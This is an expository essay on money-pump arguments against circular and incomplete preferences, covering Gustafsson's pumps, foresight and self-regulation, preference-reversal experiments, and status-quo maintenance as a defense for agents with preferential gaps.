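# Trade refusal, status-quo bias and other cheap defenses against money pumps

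## What is a money pump, and what counts as a defense against one?

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, following its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. The usual example is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever it holds, it would rather have one of the others, so anyone who knows its preferences can charge it for one swap after another until it has its original item back and less money. Philosophers and economists use this possibility to argue that circular preferences are irrational. One reply is that the agent doesn't have to keep trading. It could refuse the offers, stop once it notices the circle, or follow some other simple habit that protects its money without changing its preferences. Whether such habits answer the argument depends on what one thinks a money pump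 proves.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of a money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate, who starts with contract A, won't give up one rank for an extra $500 but will give up two for an extra $1,000. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For a $20 bribe, the dean lets her swap A for C. For another $20 she swaps C for B, and for a third $20 she swaps B for A. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to offer her C again.

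A person can have circular preferences like these without being confused. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when she can't taste the difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The same pattern can arise when someone compares options on three criteria and prefers whichever does better on two of them.

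### Preferences, gaps and the four axioms

Gustafsson bases his definitions on one relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. The agent is indifferent between them if each is at least as preferred as the other, and has a preferential gap if neither is. A young man who cannot rank caring for his mother against fighting for his country might have such a gap. A preference cycle is a circle of strict preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

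A gap looks much like indifference from the outside, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. We can tell them apart by making one option slightly worse. A souring of A, written A−, is just like A except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about (usually the agent has a little less money), and a sweetening, A+, is certainly better in such a respect. If I am indifferent between an apple and an orange, adding a penny to the price of the apple makes me prefer the orange. If I have a gap between them, I may still prefer neither after the penny is added. Gustafsson includes this insensitivity in his definition of a gap, because otherwise one could replace every indifference with a gap without having to change anything in the agent's behavior.

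Money-pump arguments usually aim to support expected utility theory. The theory concerns prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it holds that a rational agent ranks prospects by their expected utility:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

Here p(o) is the probability that prospect X gives outcome o, and u is a function that assigns each outcome a number. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms guarantee that such a function exists.

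- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. There are no gaps.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z. Any preference cycle breaks this.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does so after the same chance of some third prospect is mixed into both. Someone who takes $1 million for sure over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but takes a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million, breaks the axiom. The second pair is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed in.
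- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who would accept no risk of sudden death, however tiny, for a second candy bar breaks it.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms is coherent, meaning that one fixed utility function over outcomes represents all its preferences. Gustafsson offers money pumps against violations of the first three axioms, but for continuity he offers only what he describes as almost a money pump.

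### How the standard pump works

The textbook version is simpler than the dean's because only the last trade costs the agent anything. The agent starts with A. An exploiter offers C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, and finally A− (A minus a payment) in exchange for B. If the agent accepts all three trades, it has paid for A when it could have kept A for free.

The last step works only if the agent prefers A− to B, which does not follow from its preferring A to B. Gustafsson therefore assumes that a strict preference is always worth some payment, perhaps a minimal one: if X ≻ Y (read "X is strictly preferred to Y"), then there is a souring of X with X ≻ X− ≻ Y. Without this assumption, an agent with cyclic preferences could trade around the cycle for free indefinitely but refuse every trade it had to pay for, so nobody could make money from it.

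The assumption may fail for agents that care only about things that come in lumps, such as whole coins or just-noticeable differences in pleasure, because even the smallest payment could be too large. Gustafsson therefore replaces the certain payment with a chance of paying. The exploiter then profits only with some probability, but still risks nothing. The payment also does not have to be money. An agent that does not care about money is not irrational to give it away, so the exploiter would have to charge something the agent does care about.

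There is also a condition on what the agent knows. Losing to someone who has more information need not be a sign of irrationality, so the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance. That makes it important how the agent thinks about its own later choices. Decision theorists distinguish four ways:

- Myopic choice treats each offer as the only one the agent will ever face.
- Naive choice picks the best available plan without asking whether the agent will keep to it.
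- Sophisticated choice predicts the agent's later choices and allows for them, usually by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and using that prediction to settle the earlier ones.
- Resolute choice keeps to an adopted plan, even where the agent would choose differently if it had never adopted one.

In the standard pump, the myopic agent makes all three trades and pays. The naive agent can also end up with A−, because it plans to get B but then trades B for A− when offered the chance. The sophisticated agent foresees that accepting B would lead to A−. If it prefers C to A−, which Gustafsson thinks plausible, it trades A for C and stops there without paying. The resolute agent can decide to keep A and stick to that decision. These escapes are provisional, because Gustafsson has other pumps that work on the sophisticated agent, and he denies that resolute choice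 is a rational way out.

### Sure losses and missed gains

Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability measures an agent's losses against what it would have had by walking away from every offer. If walking away would leave it with X, it must not knowingly follow a plan that leaves it with X−. Suppose the candidate starts with A and ends with C−, though other choices would have given her C for free. She has overpaid, but she may still prefer C− to A, and she has not paid for anything she could have kept.

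It also matters whether the agent's preferences force it to go along with the pump. In a forcing pump, they rationally require it to go along at every step. In other pumps, they permit this but don't require it. For example, an agent with a preferential gap between A and B could trade A for B and then B for A−, but it could also stop at B. An agent is unexploitable if its own preferences never force it into a sure loss.

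A stricter standard also requires that the agent never pass up a sure gain. An agent that meets this standard can be called an opportunist. An agent that refuses every trade can't be exploited, but it isn't an opportunist, because it would refuse to trade A for A+ even with no other conditions attached.

*On Money Pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and states a separate requirement, maximal opportunism. It shows that behavior can meet both while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Cubitt and Sugden had to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism to derive choices that follow a single ordering and obey the sure-thing principle (roughly, that a gamble better in one event and no worse in the other is better overall). This is encouraging for anyone hoping to protect an agent without repairing its preferences, because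 it suggests that even taking every sure gain, in their sense, does not by itself require coherence.

The money-pump argument shouldn't be built on the stricter standard because, as Gustafsson points out, it would then condemn preferences that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose an agent merely prefers more money to less, and an exploiter offers it A+ for A, then A++ for A+, and so on without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep its winnings by turning down the next offer. If it never turns one down, it must hand everything back along with an extra payment, and it ends with A−.

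Each offer looks worth taking, but taking all of them leaves the agent worse off than taking none. Backward induction needs a last choice to start from, and here there is none, so Gustafsson uses a proof by contradiction instead. Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, the agent would then predict that accepting leads to A−, and since it prefers A, it would have to refuse, which contradicts the supposition. So its preferences don't force it into a loss, but they do force it to miss a gain, because wherever it stops, it could have done better by taking one more offer and then stopping. Anyone who likes money would face the same problem, so if missing a sure gain proved an agent irrational, it would be irrational to like money.

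It is also unclear where the agent should stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that it should walk away with A at once, because every later stopping point is arbitrary. An agent that plans to stop after an enormous number of steps will, when it gets there, have no reason not to go on for as many again.

All of this depends on an endless series of offers. In a finite series, an agent that has coherent preferences and uses foresight gets the best outcome open to it, so an agent that passes up a sure gain does worse than it could. Passing up the gain may not be irrational, but it is the main drawback of cheap defenses.

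### A test of rationality or a forecast

Money pumps have two uses, and what counts as a defense depends on the use. Gustafsson uses them to test whether preferences are rational. He assumes that if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation, because an agent's rationality should not depend on the luck of never being offered the wrong trades. He therefore rejects Richard Pettigrew's objection that an agent may think such offers unlikely, and Derek Parfit's observation that cyclic preferences may also have good effects, as irrelevant. He also doesn't count it as a defense that real people do not let themselves be pumped repeatedly, since he thinks someone who escapes by changing her preferences has learned what the argument was meant to teach.

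A defense must leave the preferences unchanged, work against every possible series of offers, and be a rational way to behave at each step. These requirements are hard to meet, but they depend heavily on the assumption about luck. Anyone who judges preferences by how well they serve an agent in its actual environment has little reason to accept that assumption.

The other use is predictive, and here likelihood matters a great deal. For example, Riley Harris's summary of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* describes the suggestion that future AI systems will maximize expected utility because anything else would leave them open to trades that end in a guaranteed loss. Predicting their behavior this way requires three claims to be true: AI systems will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict what expected-utility maximizers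 do. Bales argues that all three are false. A cheap defense that worked would count against the second, because an agent could then avoid exploitation while keeping its incoherent preferences, unless the agent turned out to be coherent under some other description. For this purpose, the defense need only work against the offers the agent is likely to meet, with drawbacks it can tolerate.

### Six ways to keep one's money

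In the dean's office example, a candidate who defends herself by refusing all trades keeps contract A and all her money, but she would also have refused a free raise. One who instead stops when she notices she is trading in a circle, but notices only once she has contract A back, loses $60 and no more.

A third rule, called status quo maintenance, is to keep what one holds unless offered something one strictly prefers. It doesn't protect this candidate, because she strictly prefers each contract the dean offers to the one she holds. It applies more naturally to preferential gaps, where it prevents the move from A to B.

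A candidate with a plan decides at the start to leave with A, and does. Another candidate remembers which contracts she has turned down and refuses any contract she likes less than one of those. She pays $20 to swap A for C, then refuses B because she prefers A to B and has already given up A. She ends with C, which she prefers to A, at a price she was willing to pay.

The last defense is to trade only when the gain reaches a set margin. Suppose the candidate values each swap at about $50 and refuses to trade for a gain of less than $60. The dean gets nothing from her. But she prefers C to A and won't pay even a penny for the exchange, which the assumption about small payments rules out. Either she is choosing against her own preference, or her preference is not strict in Gustafsson's sense.

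## Can an agent with cyclic preferences escape by seeing the trap or stopping?

The candidate in the dean's office could simply walk out, as Frederic Schick replied to the money-pump argument in 1986. He wrote that someone who sees what is in store "may well reject the offer and thus stop the pump". Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, quotes this line as an example of a common response. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, finds a similar thought in David Lewis, who was writing about bookmakers who offer sets of bets on which the bettor is bound to lose. Lewis remarked that if you see such a bookmaker coming, you can refuse to do business with him. He did not think this settled the matter, because the bettor would still hold two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

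An agent could follow Schick's advice either by noticing the pattern after a trade or two and quitting, or by working out where the series leads before making the first trade.

### Stopping after a trade or two

An agent that quits partway has to pick the right moment. If the candidate stops after one $20 swap, she has C, which she prefers to A. If she stops after two, she has paid $40 and has B, which she likes less than A. Only the first stopping point leaves her better off by her own preferences. In Levy's version of Schick's reply, the victim "gets the drift" after two paid swaps, which is too late. By then he has traded the assistant professorship he started with for the full professorship, which he likes less.

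A more mechanical rule is for the agent to stop trading as soon as it holds something it has held before. This limits the loss to one round of fees, which is n × f for a cycle of n options and a fee of f per swap, or $60 in the candidate's case. The rule helps against what the online essay *Money pumping* calls a strong money pump, which returns both parties to exactly the same assets before any lottery comes due. The exploiter can then repeat the cycle, charging fees each time, until the agent runs out of cash or changes its preferences. In a weak money pump, the agent merely ends up where it would have been without trading, and lotteries may have come due along the way. If that prevents a second round, the rule saves nothing, because it takes effect only after the first loss.

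Even against a strong pump, several things can defeat the rule:

- The cycle may be long. Suppose the coffee drinker faces a hundred cups, each with a few more grains of sugar than the one before, and her preferences run in a circle through all of them. At 10 cents a swap, one lap costs her $10.
- The exploiter may disguise the return. After paying a fee, the agent never has exactly what it had before, so the rule must ignore differences in money. The dean could still hand back contract A with a different office number on it. A rule loose enough to catch this may also block trades that are real improvements.
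- Someone else may take over. If the agent stops trading only with the person who pumped it, every new exploiter gets a lap of his own.
- The agent may forget what it held, in which case it can't recognize the return at all.

Capping the loss also doesn't answer someone who uses money pumps to test whether preferences are rational. As Gustafsson notes, Schick himself pointed out that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough for the argument.

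### Looking ahead

An agent can use backward induction to work out when to stop trading. In the standard pump, it foresees that accepting B would lead to A−, so it trades A for C and then stops, having paid nothing.

The agent can refuse the trade without acting against its preferences. It prefers B to C, but it wouldn't end up with B if it traded. But this defense depends on how the exploiter arranges the offers. Dougherty points out that foresight helps only if declining an offer lets the agent keep what it has.

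Wlodek Rabinowicz removed that feature in 2000 with a persistent exploiter, who makes exactly three offers in total and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. If the candidate turns down C at the start, the dean offers it again. With two offers left, she would swap A for C and then C for B, and end with B. If she accepts C at the start, she will go on to swap it for B and then B for A−. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts all three trades and pays, even though she foresaw the whole series.

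The argument's weak point is its assumption about how the agent would choose after a mistake. If backward induction is right, refusing the first offer is irrational. But to work out what a refusal would lead to, she has to assume that she would choose rationally afterwards, and it is unclear why she should trust herself to do so when she has just been irrational. Gustafsson shows that a different set of predictions is also consistent. Suppose she expects to end with C if she accepts and with B if she refuses. Then she should refuse, since she prefers B to C. Accepting is then irrational, and the poor choices she predicts would come only after she had accepted.

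Rabinowicz answered that in such a short series, an agent could explain one lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty replied that some agents have so little confidence in their own rationality that one mistake might destroy that confidence.

### Paying at the first offer

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the problem by reversing the order of the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the agent starts with A, and the offers end once it accepts one. The exploiter first offers A−, in effect asking for money in return for nothing. If the agent refuses, he offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A.

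The agent prefers A− to B, B to C, and C to A, and it works backward from the last offer:

| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept, since C ≻ A |
| Second: B for A | B | C, by the third offer | Accept, since B ≻ C |
| First: A− for A | A− | B, by the second offer | Accept, since A− ≻ B |

So the agent pays at once. In the dean's office, the candidate pays $20 to keep contract A, which she already has, because she knows that otherwise she would swap it for B. She would like to refuse all three offers and keep A for free, but she can predict that she wouldn't refuse them all.

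Cycle detection does not help here, because the candidate makes only one trade and has already paid by the time any holding repeats.

The pump also avoids the problem about trust, as a proof by contradiction shows. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The candidate would then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, so she would still trust herself. Suppose it were also rational to refuse the second offer. She would then expect to take C at the third, but she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational. She would therefore take B at the second offer. But she prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer isn't rational either. The proof requires only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, as long as she has made no mistake. It doesn't depend on how she would behave after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that the same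 proof fails for the pump with repeated offers, where the recommended choice at the start is followed by further choices.

The pump can also take much more than $20. Suppose the agent would always pay one cent more for the option it prefers, however much it has already paid. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz arrange a series in which the last offer is C minus $0.01, the one before it B minus $0.02, the one before that A minus $0.03, and so on back to a first offer of A minus $1,000,000.02. The agent prefers each offer to the one that would follow it, so by backward induction it accepts the first and gives up more than a million dollars in a single trade. The series contains about a hundred million offers, so this is hardly a practical fraud, and the argument fails for an agent that trades only for gains above a fixed margin. But it shows that stopping after one lap puts no general limit on the loss.

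One might object that the candidate does nothing wrong by paying, since she can't make her later self refuse B and so never had the power to keep A. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational, given her preferences. But he faults the preferences themselves, because their cycle is the reason she can't count on keeping A.

### When accepting is better whatever comes next

Dougherty's deluxe pump (2014) doesn't use backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she already has. A seller offers her strawberry for vanilla plus a small payment, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. He makes all three offers whether or not she accepts the earlier ones.

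If she accepts all three trades, she ends with one pint of each and less money. Seeing this in advance doesn't give her a reason to refuse the first trade. If she refuses it but accepts the other two, she ends with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money, but she would rather have a pint of strawberry than the second pint of vanilla and the money she saved. Whatever she does about the later offers, she prefers the result of accepting the one in front of her.

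The argument applies to fewer cases than the Upfront pump. It doesn't cover goods that don't come in interchangeable units, such as professorships. It also doesn't cover someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but become transitive once she has two or more, and Dougherty admits that he can't extend it to her. Finally, it assumes that accepting one trade doesn't affect whether Jones accepts the others. If refusing the first would cause her to refuse the rest, she should refuse it. Dougherty tries to guarantee this independence by assuming that her preferences stay fixed and that they alone determine her choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't think this is enough, because one choice could make her irrational in the next, and she might then turn down a trade just because she preferred it.

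Jones resembles the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Brian Hedden uses this similarity to argue that agents who fall for money pumps need not be irrational, since nobody concludes from the dilemma that its players are irrational. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises because the players want different things. A single agent with stable preferences wants the same things throughout and knows what it chose earlier, so we would expect it to be able to coordinate with itself.

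### Refusing options that lead somewhere bad

Self-regulation is a more careful form of foresight. The agent works out which outcomes of its available plans it would choose if it could pick one directly. It then avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to an outcome it would not have picked. In the Upfront pump, it would never pick A− directly, because it prefers A to A− and to everything that it prefers A− to. So it refuses the first offer and keeps its money.

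Gustafsson replies that the proof about the Upfront pump still applies, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent has adopted self-regulation. If the proof is sound, the agent is irrational to refuse. Arif Ahmed, who has defended self-regulation, answers that a self-regulating agent avoids exploitation even if it is irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational. He is right, but Ahmed's point matters for predicting whether an agent will lose its money.

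Gustafsson therefore adds a pump that takes money even from an agent that regulates itself. Suppose the agent has a lottery ticket that gives A, B or C with equal chances. An exploiter offers to let the agent keep the ticket for a small fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers, for twice the fee, to replace the result with the option the agent prefers to it: C in place of A, A in place of B, or B in place of C. The agent would accept any of these swaps, so refusing at the start leaves it with the same equal chances of A, B and C, minus twice the fee.

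Both courses cost money, and the agent would choose neither if it could keep the ticket for free. Self-regulation requires it to avoid such options only where it can, and here it can't. It pays the small fee because that is better than paying double. To keep the ticket for free, it would have to turn down a trade that it preferred once the draw had happened.

John Cantwell proposed a simpler pump in which the agent overpays no matter what it does at the first step. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't count this as exploitation, because the agent may overpay for something other than what it started with.

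### Choosing from all three at once

Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the case against cyclic preferences doesn't depend on a series of trades. If the candidate must choose one of the three contracts with all of them available at once, she has no offers to refuse and no later trades to foresee, but she will prefer another contract to whichever one she takes. On this view, the money pump only illustrates a fault that is present at a single moment.

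Levy argues that this version is open to the same kind of reply as the original. The candidate's preferences between pairs don't determine what she prefers when all three are available. She could pick at random or treat the larger choice as a new situation. John Broome's example of Maurice illustrates this. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying home, because staying home when he could have climbed would seem cowardly. He may happily go to Rome if offered all three.

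One could treat staying home rather than going to Rome and staying home rather than going to the mountains as different options, in which case Maurice's preferences are not cyclic. Levy accepts that options can't always be divided this way, or no preferences would ever count as cyclic. But he thinks that even an agent with truly cyclic preferences may rank the options differently when it sees all three together.

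Levy's argument is a good reason not to rely only on the single choice, because that case depends on the assumption that preferences between pairs carry over to larger sets. The argument is much weaker against the Upfront pump, where the agent compares only two results at each step, given what it predicts about the later steps. The agent's cyclic preferences settle those comparisons.

### Refusing what one prefers

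The agent can still keep her money by refusing every offer. In the Upfront pump, the candidate turns down all three and leaves with A. But the dean's last offer is C for A, with no fee and no further offers. She can't lose money by accepting, and she strictly prefers C. If she would accept, the reasoning that led her to pay at the start applies again. To avoid paying, she has to act against a strict preference somewhere in the series, or expect that she would.

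Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to choose against the preference one has at the moment of choice. The description of each outcome should already include everything the agent cares about, so nothing else can justify refusing a trade the agent prefers to make. A defender of resolute choice would say that an earlier plan can justify it.

Schick suggested that the candidate might prefer A− to B in general but B to A− when she could have kept A for free. Refusing A− would then fit her preferences. Gustafsson replies that if we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, we can make any series of choices look rational. He allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. Once she can no longer have A, he argues, her earlier chance to keep it is a sunk cost, which it isn't rational to care about.

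Gustafsson extends this to the first offer of the Upfront pump. The candidate still has A at that point, but she knows she would trade it away, so she should already regard it as lost. This is the most contestable step, because many people mind paying for what they already have and wouldn't call that a mistake. He acknowledges that his limit on what an agent may care about goes beyond purely formal decision theory. But even if the candidate is allowed to care about being cheated, that gives her no reason to refuse the dean's last offer, because he can no longer cheat her by then.

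### What people do when someone pumps them

*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews experiments in which economists ran money pumps on real people. Subjects compare a safe bet, such as a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4, with a risky one that usually loses $1.50 but sometimes wins $16. Many choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one, an inconsistency called preference reversal. Suppose someone prices the safe bet at $3 and the risky one at $5. An experimenter can sell her the risky bet for $5, swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and buy that back for $3, leaving her with no bet and $2 poorer.

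Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, ran a money pump on subjects who had a $7 stake. The subjects chose between six pairs of bets and priced all twelve bets. They knew that the experimenter could make any transaction consistent with their answers, but not that he planned to pump them. In the arbitrage group, he ran one round of trades for each pair on which a subject had shown a preference reversal. All subjects then repeated the tasks.

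| Measure | Arbitrage group | Group without arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per subject, first run | 2.42 | 1.89 |
| Reversals per subject, second run | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, first run | $3.27 | $4.79 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, second run | $1.77 | $3.41 |

After losing money, subjects reversed about a third less often, compared with about a tenth less often in the group that had not been pumped. But after one round of losses they still reversed on an average of 1.6 of the six pairs. The price gaps shrank in both groups, which suggests that practice alone accounted for some of the improvement.

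Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made it easier for subjects to see that inconsistency lost them money. They showed 83 subjects one pair of bets at a time, ran the pump as soon as someone's prices and choice disagreed, and repeated the pair until they agreed. On the first pair, 29 subjects reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses to become consistent. Five of these 29 reversed again on the second pair, and none did on the third. Some of the other subjects first reversed on a later pair, which brought the totals to 16 on the second pair and 7 on the third.

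So people do learn to stop losing money when the loss is immediate and easy to trace. The subjects escaped by changing their answers. They couldn't escape the way Schick described, by refusing a trade halfway through, because they had to honor the prices they had stated. Braga also points out that Chu and Chu's subjects never got to play the bets. They could protect themselves by stating matching numbers, whatever they thought of the bets.

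Most of the subjects in such experiments probably didn't have cyclic preferences. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested this by asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money between the two prices they had given. Only 10% of the 620 testable reversals came from cyclic choices. In about two-thirds, people had overpriced the risky bet, since they chose the sum of money over it after saying the bet was worth more. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz later re-evaluated the experimental data in *Preference Reversals* and found that when people had a financial reason to answer truthfully, a model of stable preferences plus random error explained their behavior. Correcting a bad price is much easier than giving up a preference, so these experiments provide little evidence of how someone with cyclic preferences would respond.

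## Does keeping what you hold unless something is clearly better prevent exploitation?

An agent with cyclic preferences can keep its money only by refusing a trade it would prefer to make, but an agent whose preferences merely have gaps can refuse the harmful trades without going against its preferences. Suppose a second candidate has a contract for a research post (A). She can't rank it against a teaching post (B), and a $20 difference wouldn't settle the matter either way. The dean offers to swap A for B for free, and she agrees because she has nothing against the swap. He then offers to swap B back for A if she pays him $20. She can't rank B against A less $20 (A−) either, so she may agree again. If she does, she ends up with her original contract and $20 less.

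This is the single-souring money pump, in which only one of the two options appears in a soured version. It works only because of the gap, since an indifferent candidate would refuse to pay. The candidate still counts as unexploitable because her preferences permit both swaps without requiring either. But if she accepts unranked swaps whenever they are offered, she will lose $20, and the dean can start again.

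A candidate who follows status quo maintenance trades only for something she strictly prefers, so she turns down B. The pump stops before the dean can charge her anything. Unlike the first candidate, she doesn't act against any of her preferences by refusing.

### Why the rule works

Suppose an agent starts with x₀ and holds x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ after successive trades. It accepts only what it strictly prefers to what it holds, so x₁ ≻ x₀, x₂ ≻ x₁, and so on. If its strict preferences are transitive, then xₙ ≻ x₀. But if an exploiter had succeeded, xₙ would be a soured version of x₀, so x₀ ≻ xₙ. Both can't be true, so no series of offers can leave the agent with a soured version of what it started with.

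The agent only has to compare each offer with what it currently holds, so it doesn't matter how many offers there are, who makes them, or whether the agent foresaw them. It is therefore not vulnerable to the long cycles, disguised returns, new exploiters and bad memory that defeat an agent that stops after one lap.

The proof still works if we weaken transitivity to the assumption that preferences have no cycles, because if xₙ were a souring of x₀, the trades and the souring would together form a cycle. Gerasimou (2015) models status-quo bias with a single preference relation that is acyclic, usually incomplete, and independent of what the agent holds.

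Michael Mandler, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, has defended the rule in papers and in his book *Economics without Preferences* (2025). He argues in the book that people who lack a preference between some options endanger goals they do have, such as having more money, if they choose arbitrarily among those options. In the introduction, he also makes the stronger claim that an agent following the rule won't end up with something worse than it could have reached by trading differently, provided it accepts every offer it strictly prefers.

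To see why, suppose the same offers arrive whatever the agent does, and that it ends with h despite having been offered y, which it strictly prefers to h. When y was offered, the agent held either h or something it later traded for h through a series of strict improvements. By transitivity, it preferred y to that holding too, so it would have accepted y and ended with y or something better, rather than h.

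The assumption about the offers matters. If the dean offers a better research contract, A+, only to people who hold the teaching contract, a candidate who refuses to swap A for B will never get A+, but loses nothing they already have.

### When strict preferences form a cycle

The rule does not protect the first candidate, whose strict preferences form a cycle. Those same preferences determine what counts as clearly better, so each of her three $20 swaps passes the test.

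Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, work out how much coherence a rule of this kind requires. They call a choice non-deteriorating if the agent judges the chosen option at least as good as some reference option, such as what it already has. They ask whether an observer who sees each choice, the available options and the reference option, but not the agent's preferences, could find a preference relation under which every choice is non-deteriorating. They exclude relations that treat two different options as equally good, since otherwise the observer could explain any behavior by saying that the agent is indifferent to everything.

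One of their examples has three options. The agent moves from y to x, from x to z, and from z back to y. The observer can explain each move by supposing that the agent ranks x over y, z over x, and y over z, but no acyclic relation fits all three moves. If the agent's preferences really are cyclic, it can obey "never move to something worse" at every step and still go in circles, paying a fee each time.

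They rule this out with a condition called reference-dependent congruence. If a chain of moves has led from y up to x, an agent that holds x never moves to y. Observed choices meet this condition exactly when an acyclic relation can explain them. Whenever an acyclic relation can explain the choices, so can a complete and transitive ordering. So an observer who knows only that an agent never moves back in this way can't tell whether the agent's preferences are complete.

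Non-deterioration is a low standard, however, because someone who turns down every trade meets it, even if she turns down a free raise. An observer who expects people to take the best available option will find the second candidate's behavior much odder.

### What the choices look like from outside

The candidate keeps whichever of A and B she already has when offered the other, so the observer concludes that she is indifferent between them. She does the same with B and A−, and he draws the same conclusion. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between A and A−, but she chooses A over A− every time.

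Her choices therefore look intransitive, although her preferences are not. Mandler describes this pattern with bundles of goods in the introduction and argues that the apparent intransitivity protects the agent. The observer mistakes a refusal to trade for a judgment about which option is better. A candidate who really would swap A for B and B for A− could be exploited.

Behavioral economists usually explain attachment to the status quo by supposing that a person's preferences change with what she owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as a set of different agents. Claims about her preferences then become hard to test, and we cannot say whether her decisions made her better or worse off. If her preferences are fixed but incomplete, we can still say that she did badly by ending up with A−. Mandler adds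 that if keeping the status quo serves people's interests, there is no reason to expect them to stop.

*The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler 2025), a chapter of the same book, gives a similar explanation for the endowment effect. Suppose someone can't say exactly how many apples a loaf of bread is worth to him, but is sure it is worth more than three and less than five. If he follows the rule, he will give up three apples for a loaf but won't part with a loaf for fewer than five. His selling price is higher than his buying price because he trades only when he is sure, even if losing a loaf hurts him no more than gaining one pleases him.

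*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) gives a general account of how to act when preferences don't settle a choice. It divides the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which covers how an agent evaluates its options, and implementation theory, which covers what the agent does when that evaluation leaves the choice open. An agent with incomplete preferences can implement them conservatively, by maintaining the status quo, or it can choose arbitrarily once and then stay consistent with that choice. On this account, the endowment effect comes from conservatism in implementing preferences, whereas the usual explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains when they evaluate their options.

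The paper's supplement reports an experiment modeled on an earlier study of vague words. In that study, Bonini and colleagues asked some Italians for the smallest height that makes a man tall, and asked others for the greatest height at which a man is not tall. The average answers were 181.5 cm and 160.5 cm, and people seemed reluctant to call a man either tall or not tall if his height fell in the 21 cm between.

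In the new experiment, 470 undergraduates answered questions about a university mug in a picture. Some imagined owning the mug and gave the price above which they would sell it. Others gave the price below which they would buy it. The rest imagined choosing between the mug and a sum of money, without owning the mug. Half of these students gave the sum above which they would take the money, and the other half gave the sum below which they would take the mug.

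| Situation | Would take the money above | Would take the mug below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or buying | $11.23 | $7.02 | $4.21 |
| Choosing, owning no mug | $9.50 | $7.36 | $2.14 |

Ownership doesn't easily explain the gap in the second row, since those students didn't own the mug. The gap fits the idea that people hesitate to commit when they are unsure what something is worth. The gap between sellers and buyers was about twice as large, so ownership may also contribute, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), so the experiment doesn't settle this. The students were also only imagining the mug and the money.

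### Several probabilities and one status quo

Gaps can come from uncertainty about facts as well as uncertainty about values. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which he first circulated in 1986, describes an agent that has a whole set of probability estimates, called Π, instead of one. It prefers gamble X to gamble Y only if X has the higher expected value under every estimate in the set:

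X ≻ Y if and only if E_π[X] > E_π[Y] for all π in Π

If the estimates disagree about which gamble is better, the agent has no preference. Bewley named the theory after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

Suppose I have a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and I think the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 60%. I prefer the ticket to 25 cents and prefer 65 cents to the ticket, but I can't rank the ticket against 40 or 50 cents. If I accept trades between options I can't rank, someone could buy the ticket from me for 40 cents and sell it back to me for 50, leaving me with the same ticket and 10 cents less.

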